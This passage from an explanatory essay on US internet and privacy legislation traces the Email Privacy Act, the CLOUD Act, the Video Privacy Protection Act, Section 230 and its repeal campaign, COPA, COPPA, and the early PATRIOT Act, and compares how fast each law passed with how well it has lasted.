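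The decision bound courts in only four states, and in 2016 the House committee noted that no other federal appeals court had made the same ruling. Its practical effect was much wider. The Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases, and made this its policy in 2013. Most providers also refused to release messages without a warrant, according to The Century Foundation, a research institute. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited another tier of the Act when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, which they had been collecting with court orders that were easier to get.

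Congress had been trying to update the Act since well before *Warshak*. A House committee sent an amending bill to the floor in October 2000 (House Judiciary Committee, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000*, 2000), and another round of hearings began in 2010. The Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for messages of any age, had 315 House sponsors, and Fortune (2016) called it the most popular bill in the House. The committee approved it 28 to 0 on 13 April 2016, and the full House passed it 419 to 0 two weeks later.

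The Senate committee never voted on its version. Senator John Cornyn proposed an amendment to expand the FBI's warrantless access to internet users' browsing history (The Washington Times, 2016). Leahy and the bill's other sponsor, Mike Lee, withdrew the bill from the markup on 9 June. Lee argued that the amendment would "swallow up the protections" in the bill (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, *Email Privacy Bill Delayed By Warrantless Search Amendment*, 2016). The House passed the bill again in February 2017, without opposition (Next TV, *House Passes Email Privacy Act*), but the Senate did not act on it.

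By then the bill mostly wrote existing practice into law, which helps explain both the unanimous votes in the House and the lack of urgency in the Senate. The old rule remains in the statute, and it mattered most to agencies outside the criminal system. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigates securities fraud in civil cases and cannot obtain criminal warrants, sent its enforcement director to testify at the House hearing in 2015. Whether the 1986 Act has been durable therefore depends on the test. It is in force, and courts and investigators apply it every day, but one appeals court has held part of it unconstitutional, and its central distinction no longer fits how people use email.

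### The CLOUD Act: a change to the same law in a spending bill

Congress closed a second gap in the 1986 Act much faster. In 2013 federal agents served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's email in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the messages in a data centre in Dublin and refused to hand them over. In July 2016 an appeals court in New York ruled that the Act did not authorise seizures abroad, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal in *United States v. Microsoft*.

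On 6 February 2018, three weeks before the oral argument in the Microsoft case, members introduced the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It requires a provider to produce data that it controls, wherever the data is stored. It also lets the executive branch make agreements with other governments so that each country's investigators can send demands directly to the other's companies. No committee held a hearing or markup on the bill. Congressional leaders put it into a spending bill of more than 2,000 pages, which the House passed on 22 March, the day after its release. President Trump signed it on 23 March, 45 days after the CLOUD Act was introduced. On 17 April the Supreme Court ended the Microsoft case because the new law had left nothing to decide.

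The CLOUD Act was less improvised than the short time between its introduction and signature suggests. Senators had proposed bills on data stored abroad since 2014, the Justice Department had sent Congress a draft of the provisions on foreign agreements in 2016, and committees had held hearings on the subject in 2016 and 2017. Still, no witness testified on the text that became law. The ACLU and other groups objected that foreign police could obtain messages from American companies without any review by an American judge, and members had no chance to vote on that point separately.

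The CLOUD Act has lasted so far. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024, and Congress has not reopened the statute. Congress could also have attached the Email Privacy Act, which had far more recorded support, to a spending bill. The CLOUD Act probably passed instead because influential groups needed it. The Justice Department wanted access to data abroad, and Microsoft and other large technology companies wanted to end a conflict between American and foreign law. Few people with influence were harmed by the 180-day rule that the Email Privacy Act would have ended.

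### A judge's rental list

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, the Washington City Paper published an article about the films Bork had rented. According to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026), a video-store clerk had given the reporter a list of 146 titles. The films were unremarkable, but members of both parties were outraged that a shop could release such a list. The Senate rejected Bork for other reasons. Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on 5 November 1988, more than thirteen months after the article.

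House and Senate subcommittees held a joint hearing on the subject that August, so Congress did not pass the law in a panic. The original bill also covered library records, but senators dropped that part because they could not agree on when the police should have access. As a result, the law prompted by the Bork case protects records of video rentals but not of library loans.

The Act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing information that identifies a consumer as having requested or obtained particular videos. The main exceptions are for disclosures made with the consumer's consent, under a warrant or court order, or in the ordinary course of business. The Act defines a consumer as a renter, purchaser or "subscriber of goods or services" from such a provider (quoted in DLA Piper, *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA*). Congress placed the ban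 in the same chapter of the federal code as the Stored Communications Act.

The Video Privacy Protection Act gets its force from its damages clause. Customers can sue, and a court can award at least $2,500, plus lawyers' fees, without proof of financial loss. People whose viewing history leaks can rarely prove such a loss. Because the minimum applies to each customer, a service that unlawfully disclosed the viewing of 100,000 customers could face a claim for $250 million.

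Congress has significantly amended the Act once. The original required written consent at the time of each disclosure, so Netflix could not let American customers agree once to share everything they watched with friends on Facebook. Netflix lobbied for a change, and a law signed in January 2013 allowed customers to consent online and up to two years in advance. Weeks earlier, the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a bill that combined this change with Leahy's warrant requirement for email, but Congress enacted only the video part.

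### Web tracking and *Salazar v. Paramount Global*

The 1988 Act applies to anyone who rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California allowed a suit against the streaming service Hulu to proceed, reasoning that "similar audio visual materials" could cover video sent over the internet. Most current suits under the Act concern tracking code that websites install for advertising. When a visitor watches a clip, the code can send the clip's title to an advertising company along with a number that identifies the visitor.

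Knisely, a lawyer at Duane Morris, attributes a large volume of class actions to the $2,500 clause. The main issues in the suits have been which businesses count as video providers, whether tracking data identify a person, and who counts as a consumer, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026).

The question of who counts as a consumer has reached the Supreme Court. Michael Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from 247Sports.com, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He alleges that code from Meta, Facebook's parent company, sent Facebook a record of what he watched. Paramount argues that a newsletter subscriber is not a video customer, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. Appeals courts had split two against two, and on 26 January 2026 the justices agreed to decide whether the law's phrase "goods or services"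 means everything a video provider offers or only its audiovisual products.

At the argument on 14 October, Justice Elena Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could ask for consent or stop selling the information. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected Salazar's literal reading. In *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, Ford (2026) expected a win for Salazar, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasised several justices' fear of a flood of lawsuits. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

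If Salazar wins, many news and retail sites that post video clips could be sued under the Act. Even if he loses, people who pay for video itself could sue. Neither result would decide whether the tracking data identify a person, and plaintiffs in some courts have already lost on that point.

### Did the slower law age better?

The 1988 Act, prompted by a scandal, has fit later technology better than the 1986 Act, which was studied at length. If a streaming company's employee gave a reporter a nominee's viewing history today, the 1988 Act would cover it, just as it would cover a video shop clerk who did the same. The 1986 Act's rule on old email reflects storage costs that disappeared within two decades. Both laws used the vocabulary of their time, but the video law defined its subject by analogy ("similar audio visual materials"), while the email law set a number of days based on how computers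 then worked. The radio laws of 1912 and 1927 differed in a similar way.

Open wording also has a drawback. After 38 years, courts are still deciding how far the 1988 Act reaches, and website owners can face large claims for a practice that nobody in 1988 had in mind. Critics see these suits as a windfall for plaintiffs' lawyers, and the payouts are not evidence that viewers have gained much privacy. But the suits make it hard to call the law trivial. It gives individuals a right to sue over the disclosure of personal data, which federal law seldom does.

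The 1986 Act also deserves credit. The House committee noted that the Act's general ban on providers disclosing the content of customers' messages has extended without amendment to private Facebook messages and YouTube videos. Two years of preparation produced a sound structure with one bad assumption, and opponents of fixing it needed to block the repair only in a Senate committee to keep that assumption in the statute.

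### The general privacy law that Congress has not passed

Both 1980s laws cover particular kinds of information, and the United States still has no general federal law on how companies collect and use personal data, although Congress has protected some groups, such as children under 13. After several years of hearings, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the bill never reached the House floor. Californian members, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken their state's own law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

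In April 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, published a joint draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. House Republican leaders opposed it, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's markup in June, just before it was due to begin. Both bills faced disputes over whether federal law should override state privacy laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue.

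The House committee began again in 2026 with a Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act. At a hearing on 3 June, its supporters presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported critics' claims that it would weaken stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the software vendor Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills before members by September.

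Delay has made the preemption dispute harder to settle. Five states had general privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022, and supporters of the new bill counted 22 by June 2026. The increase gives companies a stronger reason to want a single national rule, but it also gives more members of Congress a state law to defend.

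## Four internet provisions of 1996 and 1998, two of which survived

Congress passed the privacy law for children under 13 in October 1998 as part of a spending bill of about 4,000 pages. The same bill made it a crime to show minors sexual material on commercial websites, but courts blocked that ban before it took effect. The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 had included a similar pair of provisions. The Supreme Court struck down its ban on "indecent" online messages to minors within seventeen months, but Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, is still in force.

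Each surviving provision became law in the same statute as a ban that did not last, so the rush of the final vote cannot explain the different outcomes. Both surviving provisions also went from introduction to signature faster than the bans that passed with them.

| Provision | Days from introduction to signature | Hearings before final passage | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecency ban (1996) | 372 | Two, both after the Senate had voted for the ban | Struck down in 1997, except for obscene material |
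| Section 230 (1996) | 223 | None on its text | In force, with an exception added in 2018 |
| Child Online Protection Act, or COPA (1998) | 347 | One in each chamber | Blocked since November 1998, finally in 2009 |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998) | 96 | One, after two years of work by a federal agency | In force, under rules revised in 2013 and 2025 |

### The Exon amendment and the cyberporn alarm

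Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, first proposed in 1994 to extend the federal law against obscene telephone calls to computer networks. The telecommunications bill that carried his proposal died when that Congress ended, and he introduced the proposal again on 1 February 1995. According to the Congressional Record, Exon told the Senate that the rest of the 1995 telecommunications bill differed little from the one the Commerce Committee had approved the year before "after extensive hearings and deliberations", but no committee had held a hearing on his proposal.

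The Senate debated Exon's amendment on 14 June 1995. Exon read out a prayer against "obscene, indecent, and destructive pornography", according to Cox (2020), a former House member who co-wrote Section 230. He also invited colleagues to his desk to look through his "little blue book", as CMC Magazine (1995) called it, of pictures copied from the internet the week before. Patrick Leahy, who had led the work on the 1986 email law, wanted the Justice Department to study the subject first. He complained that the amendment could undo years of work on privacy "without a hearing or even consideration by the Judiciary Committee" (Congressional Record). The Senate adopted the amendment by 84 votes to 16.

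The best-known evidence for the ban appeared after the Senate vote. At the end of June, Time magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn" based on a study in the Georgetown Law Journal by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures on Usenet, a system of public discussion boards, were pornographic. On 26 June, twelve days after the vote, Grassley (1995), in *Cyberporn*, cited Georgetown and put the Time article in the Congressional Record to support his own bill.

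The study was discredited within weeks. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University pointed out that the 83.5 percent figure covered only a small set of discussion groups devoted to pictures. Most of Rimm's material came from private dial-up boards that charged adults for access and were not part of the open internet. Time itself had reported that pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet about 11.5 percent of internet traffic. The magazine soon acknowledged the criticism in a second article. Rimm's study cannot explain the Senate vote, though it may have made members less willing to soften the ban afterwards.

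The Senate Judiciary Committee held the first hearing on children's access to such material on 24 July, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 1995). The same week, two House subcommittees examined parental-control software, and law enforcement officials told them that Exon had chosen the wrong approach. The two chambers then negotiated the final telecommunications bill. On 5 December, a senator objected that the negotiators were writing new federal crimes although none of them sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee (Congressional Record 1995).

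That month the House negotiators voted 17 to 16 to replace a narrower standard, which covered material "harmful to minors", with "indecent". Congress passed the whole Act on 1 February 1996, by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, and President Bill Clinton signed it a week later. The next day Leahy (1996), in *Floor Statement On Repealing The Communications Decency Act*, introduced a bill to undo the ban.

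The ban created two crimes, each punishable by up to two years in prison: knowingly sending an "obscene or indecent" message to someone under 18, and displaying "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material online where a minor could see it. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had made good-faith, effective efforts to keep minors out, or that they had checked ages with a credit card or an adult access code.

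### *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*

Congress expected a challenge and wrote a fast track into the Act, with a hearing before three judges and a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. Civil liberties groups sued at once. The three judges blocked most of the ban in June 1996, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* on 26 June 1997.

Justice John Paul Stevens first considered how strictly to review the ban. The government relied on earlier rulings that allowed limits on selling sexual magazines to minors, on an offensive afternoon radio programme and on the location of adult cinemas. Stevens found the ban broader than any of these limits. Unlike the 1996 ban, the magazine law let parents buy the material for their children, applied only to sales and defined what it covered. The Court had upheld radio regulation in 1943 because frequencies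 were scarce, but that reasoning did not apply to the internet. The ban therefore had to meet the most demanding test for laws that restrict speech by its content, which required the government to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children as well.

Congress had not defined "indecent" or explained how it differed from "patently offensive". Because violators could go to prison, cautious speakers would avoid saying anything that might be illegal. Stevens wrote that a parent who emailed birth-control information to their 17-year-old at college could face prison if people in the college town found the message offensive.

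The ban's effect on adults was the main problem. The trial judges had found no effective way to check the age of people using email, discussion groups or chat rooms. Websites could ask for a credit card, but most non-commercial sites could not afford the checks. A speaker who could not exclude minors could comply only by staying silent. An opponent could enter a chat room and announce that a 17-year-old was present, exposing every other speaker to prosecution.

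The government had not shown that narrower measures would fail. The trial judges expected reasonably effective filtering software for parents to be widely available soon, and Congress could also have exempted material of artistic or educational value. Stevens added that the lack of detailed findings, "or even hearings" on the ban's special problems, helped persuade the Court that Congress had not tailored it narrowly. The Court removed the words "or indecent" from the definition of the first crime, leaving the ban on sending obscene material to minors in place, and struck down the second crime altogether.

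While the case was under way, Cannon (1996) argued in *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act* that the record of the ban's passage helped to show that it was unconstitutional and would not work, and the journal published an invited reply from Exon. He compared the internet to an adult bookshop that let children browse, and called the judges' point about age checks faulty because the internet's design was "infinitely changeable". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, took a similar view in a partial dissent. She agreed that most of the ban failed "as of 1997", but thought that Congress might one day be able to create an adults-only zone online if reliable age checks existed.

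### Section 230 and the Prodigy ruling

Section 230 was a response to a court ruling against the online service Prodigy. In October 1994 an anonymous user posted on Prodigy's financial message board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In a similar case in 1991, a federal judge had cleared a rival service, CompuServe, because, like a bookshop, it did not review what it carried. But on 24 May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was responsible for its users' posts, as a newspaper is for what it prints, because it screened them for offensive language.

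An online service could thus reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. *Accidents On the Information Superhighway* (Caden and Lucas, 1996) discussed the two rulings together with the bills in Congress. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced one of those bills five weeks after the Prodigy ruling. The House added it to the telecommunications bill on 4 August 1995 by 420 votes to 4.

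Under the Cox-Wyden text, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. If the law had existed in 1994, Stratton Oakmont could still have sued the person who wrote the post, but not Prodigy, whether Prodigy deleted the post or left it up. Leaving it up would have served readers better, because Stratton Oakmont's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

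In Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020), Cox rejects some critics' view that Section 230 was half of a bargain, in which websites got protection from lawsuits in return for accepting Exon's ban. On their view, the Supreme Court upset the balance when it struck down the ban. The sequence of votes supports Cox, because the House adopted the Cox-Wyden amendment before it had accepted Exon's ban, and the negotiators put both in the final Act months later.

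Congress studied Section 230 no more than it studied the ban. In *Reno* the Court observed that members had added everything in Title V of the Act, which contains both provisions, either after the hearings ended or during floor debate. But Section 230 addressed a specific problem in a short text that members could check against a court ruling.

### Why Section 230 lasted

Judges read Section 230 broadly from the start. In April 1995 an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to remove the posts, but similar ones kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his lawsuit against the company even though he had told it about the posts. Other courts followed. Businesses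 could then host posts from millions of strangers without reading them first, and some grew into large companies that had reason to defend the law.

The drafting of Section 230 also helped it last. The text refers to an "interactive computer service" and names no particular product, so it covered social networks and video sites that did not exist in 1996. It has no sunset clause, and it does not depend on an agency because defendants raise it themselves when they are sued.

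Its critics have also disagreed about what to change. Many Democrats think the law lets platforms leave up too much harmful material, while many Republicans think it lets them take down too much lawful speech. Even a majority unhappy with the law cannot replace it while its members want opposite changes. The Supreme Court had a chance to narrow Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without interpreting the law.

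Section 230 does less well on the test of fit with technology. It protects a service from liability for what "another" person provides, but modern platforms choose what each user sees. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a mother to sue TikTok after its software recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers such recommendations or text composed by a chatbot.

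### The campaign to repeal it

On 17 December 2025, ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Its lead sponsors, the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Dick Durbin, argue that no other large industry has such protection. Graham's office (2025) described the platforms as unregulated companies that make billions from advertising next to criminal material. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Senator Dick Durbin's office, 2025), Durbin says companies harm children because they put profits first. A former House leader told The Washington Times (2026) that Section 230 was written for "dumb pipe" carriers, and that today's companies use algorithms that make harm more likely.

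The sponsors intend the delay as a bargaining tool. An advocate from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told California Insider that lawmakers would "have two years to figure this out." Republican Harriet Hageman's House bill would leave much less time, ending Section 230 at the end of December 2026.

Defenders of Section 230 answer that repeal would hurt the wrong people. *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* (Doctorow, 2026) argues that small, well-run online communities are the most exposed to legal threats, while Facebook could afford the lawsuits and would face fewer competitors. On this view, the law helps most at the start of a case. Suppose a restaurant sues the volunteer who runs a neighbourhood forum over a diner's angry review. With Section 230, a judge can dismiss the case before the volunteer has to hand over documents or prepare for trial. Without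 it, the volunteer might still win, perhaps because the review was true, but only after paying a lawyer for months, so most volunteers would delete the review.

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, weakened that early exit by holding in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), the judges treated the law as protection from liability but not from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects services without Meta's money to respond by removing more of what their users write.

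The dispute is largely about how much of the harm comes from users' posts and how much from the platforms' own design. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable, and Durbin cited the verdicts in renewing the call for repeal, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). But Section 230 was in force when the juries reached those verdicts, which undercuts the claim that the law keeps every family out of court. The verdicts may be overturned. Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out the one against it, arguing that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's posts and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

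Judges disagree as well. In July 2026 a federal appeals court continued to block a Texas law on monitoring and filtering by platforms, with Judge James Ho dissenting. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, warned that Ho's dissent would undermine Section 230.

Repeal looks unlikely in the short run. A Senate committee heard testimony on changing the law on 18 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). But even Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the sunset bill, told Medill, Northwestern University's student news service, that a separate children's safety bill had stronger support from both parties. Neither repeal bill had become law by early December, and both will die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

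A sunset would also make the law expire unless Congress renewed it, so its defenders, rather than its critics, would need 60 votes in the Senate.

### COPA, the second attempt at a ban

After *Reno*, supporters of the indecency ban drafted a replacement. Senator Dan Coats, a co-sponsor of the Exon amendment, introduced it on 8 November 1997. This time members held hearings, in a Senate committee in February 1998 and a House subcommittee that September. They also addressed many of the Court's objections in the bill's text.

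| What the Court had criticised in 1997 | What COPA did |
|---|---|
| The ban covered email, discussion groups and chat rooms | Covered only the World Wide Web |
| It covered libraries, charities and private individuals | Covered only communication "for commercial purposes" |
| It did not define "indecent" | Used "harmful to minors", with a three-part definition |
| It had no exception for valuable material | Exempted material with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors |
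| It applied to 17-year-olds | Protected only those under 17 |

A website operator who broke the law faced six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, with further penalties for each day of violation. As in 1996, checking visitors' ages by credit card or adult code was a defence. The Justice Department warned the House on 5 October 1998 that the bill would raise constitutional problems and might divert prosecutors from more serious crimes. Two days later the House passed it under suspension of the rules. Negotiators then put it in the omnibus spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October.

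The ACLU sued the next day, and the case lasted more than ten years. Judge Lowell Reed in Philadelphia blocked the law in November 1998. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the block because the law judged websites by "community standards", and a web publisher, which cannot choose which towns it reaches, would have to satisfy the strictest town in the country. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that this reason alone was not enough and sent the case back. The appeals court blocked the law again, on broader grounds.

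The Supreme Court kept COPA blocked on 29 June 2004, by five votes to four, in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared the law with filtering software that parents could install at home. Filters left adults free to see what they wanted, and could also screen email and block foreign websites that American prosecutors could hardly reach. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of material harmful to minors came from overseas. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer replied that filters already existed when Congress acted, and that children were still finding pornography. He thought the Court should compare filters alone with filters plus the law.

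Because the evidence was five years old, the majority ordered a trial. In 2005 the government demanded search records from Google to try to show that filters failed. A judge made the company hand over 50,000 web addresses but no users' searches. After the trial, Reed found in March 2007 that good filters blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material, and he made the ban on enforcement permanent. The appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2008, and on 21 January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Nobody was prosecuted under COPA, though its text remains in the federal code.

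### COPPA: a report first, the details later

The children's privacy law in the same spending bill had taken shape outside Congress. In 1996 a campaign group complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, about KidsCom, a website that offered children prizes for answering questions about themselves. The FTC's staff held workshops and in July 1997 set out the principle that a site should normally get a parent's permission before passing on information that could identify a child.

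In June 1998 the FTC reported to Congress that, of 212 children's websites it had examined, 89 percent collected personal information from children and only 23 percent told them to ask their parents first. Senator Richard Bryan introduced a bill on 17 July, and a subcommittee heard witnesses on 23 September. Clinton signed the law four weeks later. It became law faster than the other three provisions, but it was the only one for which an agency had gathered evidence before anyone wrote the bill.

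COPPA applies to websites aimed at children under 13 and to others whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must explain what information they collect, get "verifiable parental consent" before collecting it, and let parents see and delete it. They may not require a child to give more information than a game needs. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue, but parents cannot.

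Congress let the FTC decide the details most likely to become outdated. The law lists kinds of personal information, such as a name, an address or a telephone number, and lets the FTC add any other identifier that allows someone to contact a particular person. It defines parental consent as any reasonable effort to obtain it, "taking into consideration available technology." In the first rule, which took effect in April 2000, the FTC accepted an email from a parent with a follow-up message for data that a company used only internally. It planned to drop this method after two years, when it expected better ones to be available, but kept it because they had not appeared.

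In 2013 the FTC extended the definition of personal information to photographs, voice recordings, a phone's location and the codes that track a child across sites. It began the next revision in 2019 and approved it on 16 January 2025, four days before a change of President. The new administration froze unpublished rules, but its FTC chairman adopted a version that was substantively the same, according to Keller and Heckman (2025). Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, and they now need a parent's separate consent for targeted advertising (Jones Day, *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*, 2025). Delegating the rules to the FTC allowed two changes without a vote in Congress, but it did not make the law quick to update, since the second revision took six years.

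The FTC has enforced COPPA against large companies. Google paid $170 million in 2019 over YouTube's tracking of children, and the game maker Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million in 2022. It is less certain that children have much more privacy. Many services avoid the law by telling users that they must be at least 13, and children lie about their age. A service for general audiences has little reason to check, because its duties begin only when it knows that a user is under 13. The age limit was a compromise. Edward Markey, the main House sponsor, had wanted 16 and said two decades later that 13 was too young.

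Congress is trying to extend protection to teenagers. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes new privacy rules for minors, by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A digital rights group warned that services would have to collect identity documents or facial scans to learn who is a teenager. Five weeks later a Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill, leaving the two chambers with different texts (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

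### Haste or court doctrine?

Haste contributed to the defeat of the 1996 ban. The Court cited the lack of hearings and listed faults that a few days of them would probably have exposed, such as undefined terms and no role for parents. The negotiators had also rejected a narrower standard by one vote. The drafters of 1912 and 1986 had likewise turned down a better rule.

COPA shows that better drafting would have helped the CDA little. COPA used the narrower standard, followed hearings and corrected most of the CDA's faults, but it still lost, by five to four rather than nearly unanimously. A limit on adults' speech had to be the least restrictive way to protect children, so any reasonably good filter was enough to defeat COPA.

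The Supreme Court applied a looser rule on 27 June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is "sexual material harmful to minors", according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. Tech Policy Press reports that a trial judge blocked the law because less restrictive measures existed, the reasoning that had defeated COPA. An appeals court reversed that part of the ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the age checks six to three.

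Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Texas law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", who can see the material once they prove their age. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Under that test, Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well than age checks. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, objects that the Court had applied the strictest test to online speech in both *Reno* and *Ashcroft*. Justice Elena Kagan made the same point in dissent, but accepted that the Texas law might have passed even that test.

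*Paxton* did not overrule the older cases. Thomas distinguished them partly because the 1996 and 1998 bans made publishing the material a crime and treated an age check only as a defence. He also stressed how much the internet had changed since then. The Congressional Research Service reads the cases similarly in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, concluding that, at the time of the two earlier rulings, online age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive way to keep children from such material.

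COPA as written might therefore still fail today, since it covered sites with any amount of the material and threatened their owners with prison. A version with a threshold for the amount of material and civil penalties would probably survive. The Texas legislature, which meets for at most 140 days every two years, deliberated no longer than Congress had in 1998, but it acted after 25 years of improvement in age checks, and a Court with different members reviewed its law.

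Section 230 and COPPA were much less vulnerable in court than the two bans, however quickly Congress wrote them. Section 230 takes away a right to sue, and people in Zeran's position have no constitutional right to damages from a company that carried someone else's words. COPPA regulates how companies collect data and leaves adults free to read and publish. The bans punished speech because of its content, and American courts review such laws most strictly. That difference explains the outcomes in both pairs better than the number of days or hearings does, although four provisions are too few to rule out other causes.

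## Surveillance law after the September 11 attacks and before the 2007 recess

None of the four internet provisions of 1996 and 1998 had an expiry date, so the two that survived the courts have never needed renewal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators wide new surveillance powers but put sunset clauses on the most disputed ones, which came up for renewal every few years and sometimes every few weeks. Some of those powers are now permanent. Others have expired, including section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. It lapsed in June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by late November.

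Section 702 grew out of an August 2007 law whose passage is the closest precedent for keeping Congress in session until it acts. President George W. Bush asked members not to leave for the summer without passing a surveillance bill, and he signed one four days after it was introduced.

### The PATRIOT Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft anti-terrorism bill on 19 September 2001 and pressed members to pass it within days. Much of the draft predated the attacks. Investigators could already get a court order for the numbers dialled from a telephone, and in 2000 the Justice Department had asked for clear authority to collect the equivalent data from email and web traffic. Two days after the attacks, the Senate added a version of that request to a spending bill by voice vote, without a hearing. Ashcroft also wanted to use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone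 to the next, in intelligence cases. They had been available in criminal cases since the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

Other parts of the draft proposed changes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that Congress passed FISA in 1978, after Senate investigators found that officials had spied on Americans for their political views. The law set up a secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and required the government to show it probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Because the government did not have to show evidence of a crime, officials also had to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of a wiretap, which stopped prosecutors from using FISA to avoid the rules for criminal wiretaps.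 Ashcroft asked to change the wording to "a purpose", and senators settled on "a significant purpose".

The House Judiciary Committee negotiated a narrower bill, with a sunset clause of about two years, and approved it 36 to 0 on 3 October. Senate leaders negotiated separately with the White House, and on 11 October the Senate passed a broader bill, with no sunset clause, 96 to 1. The next day House leaders replaced the committee's text with a bill close to the Senate's, and the House passed it 337 to 79 after members had only hours to read it.

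Negotiators then settled the differences without a formal conference, while letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices. The final text reached the House on 23 October. The House passed it under suspension of the rules the next day, 357 to 66, and the Senate passed it on 25 October, 98 to 1. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. The Act kept the idea of a sunset from the House committee's unanimous bill, and sixteen of its surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005.

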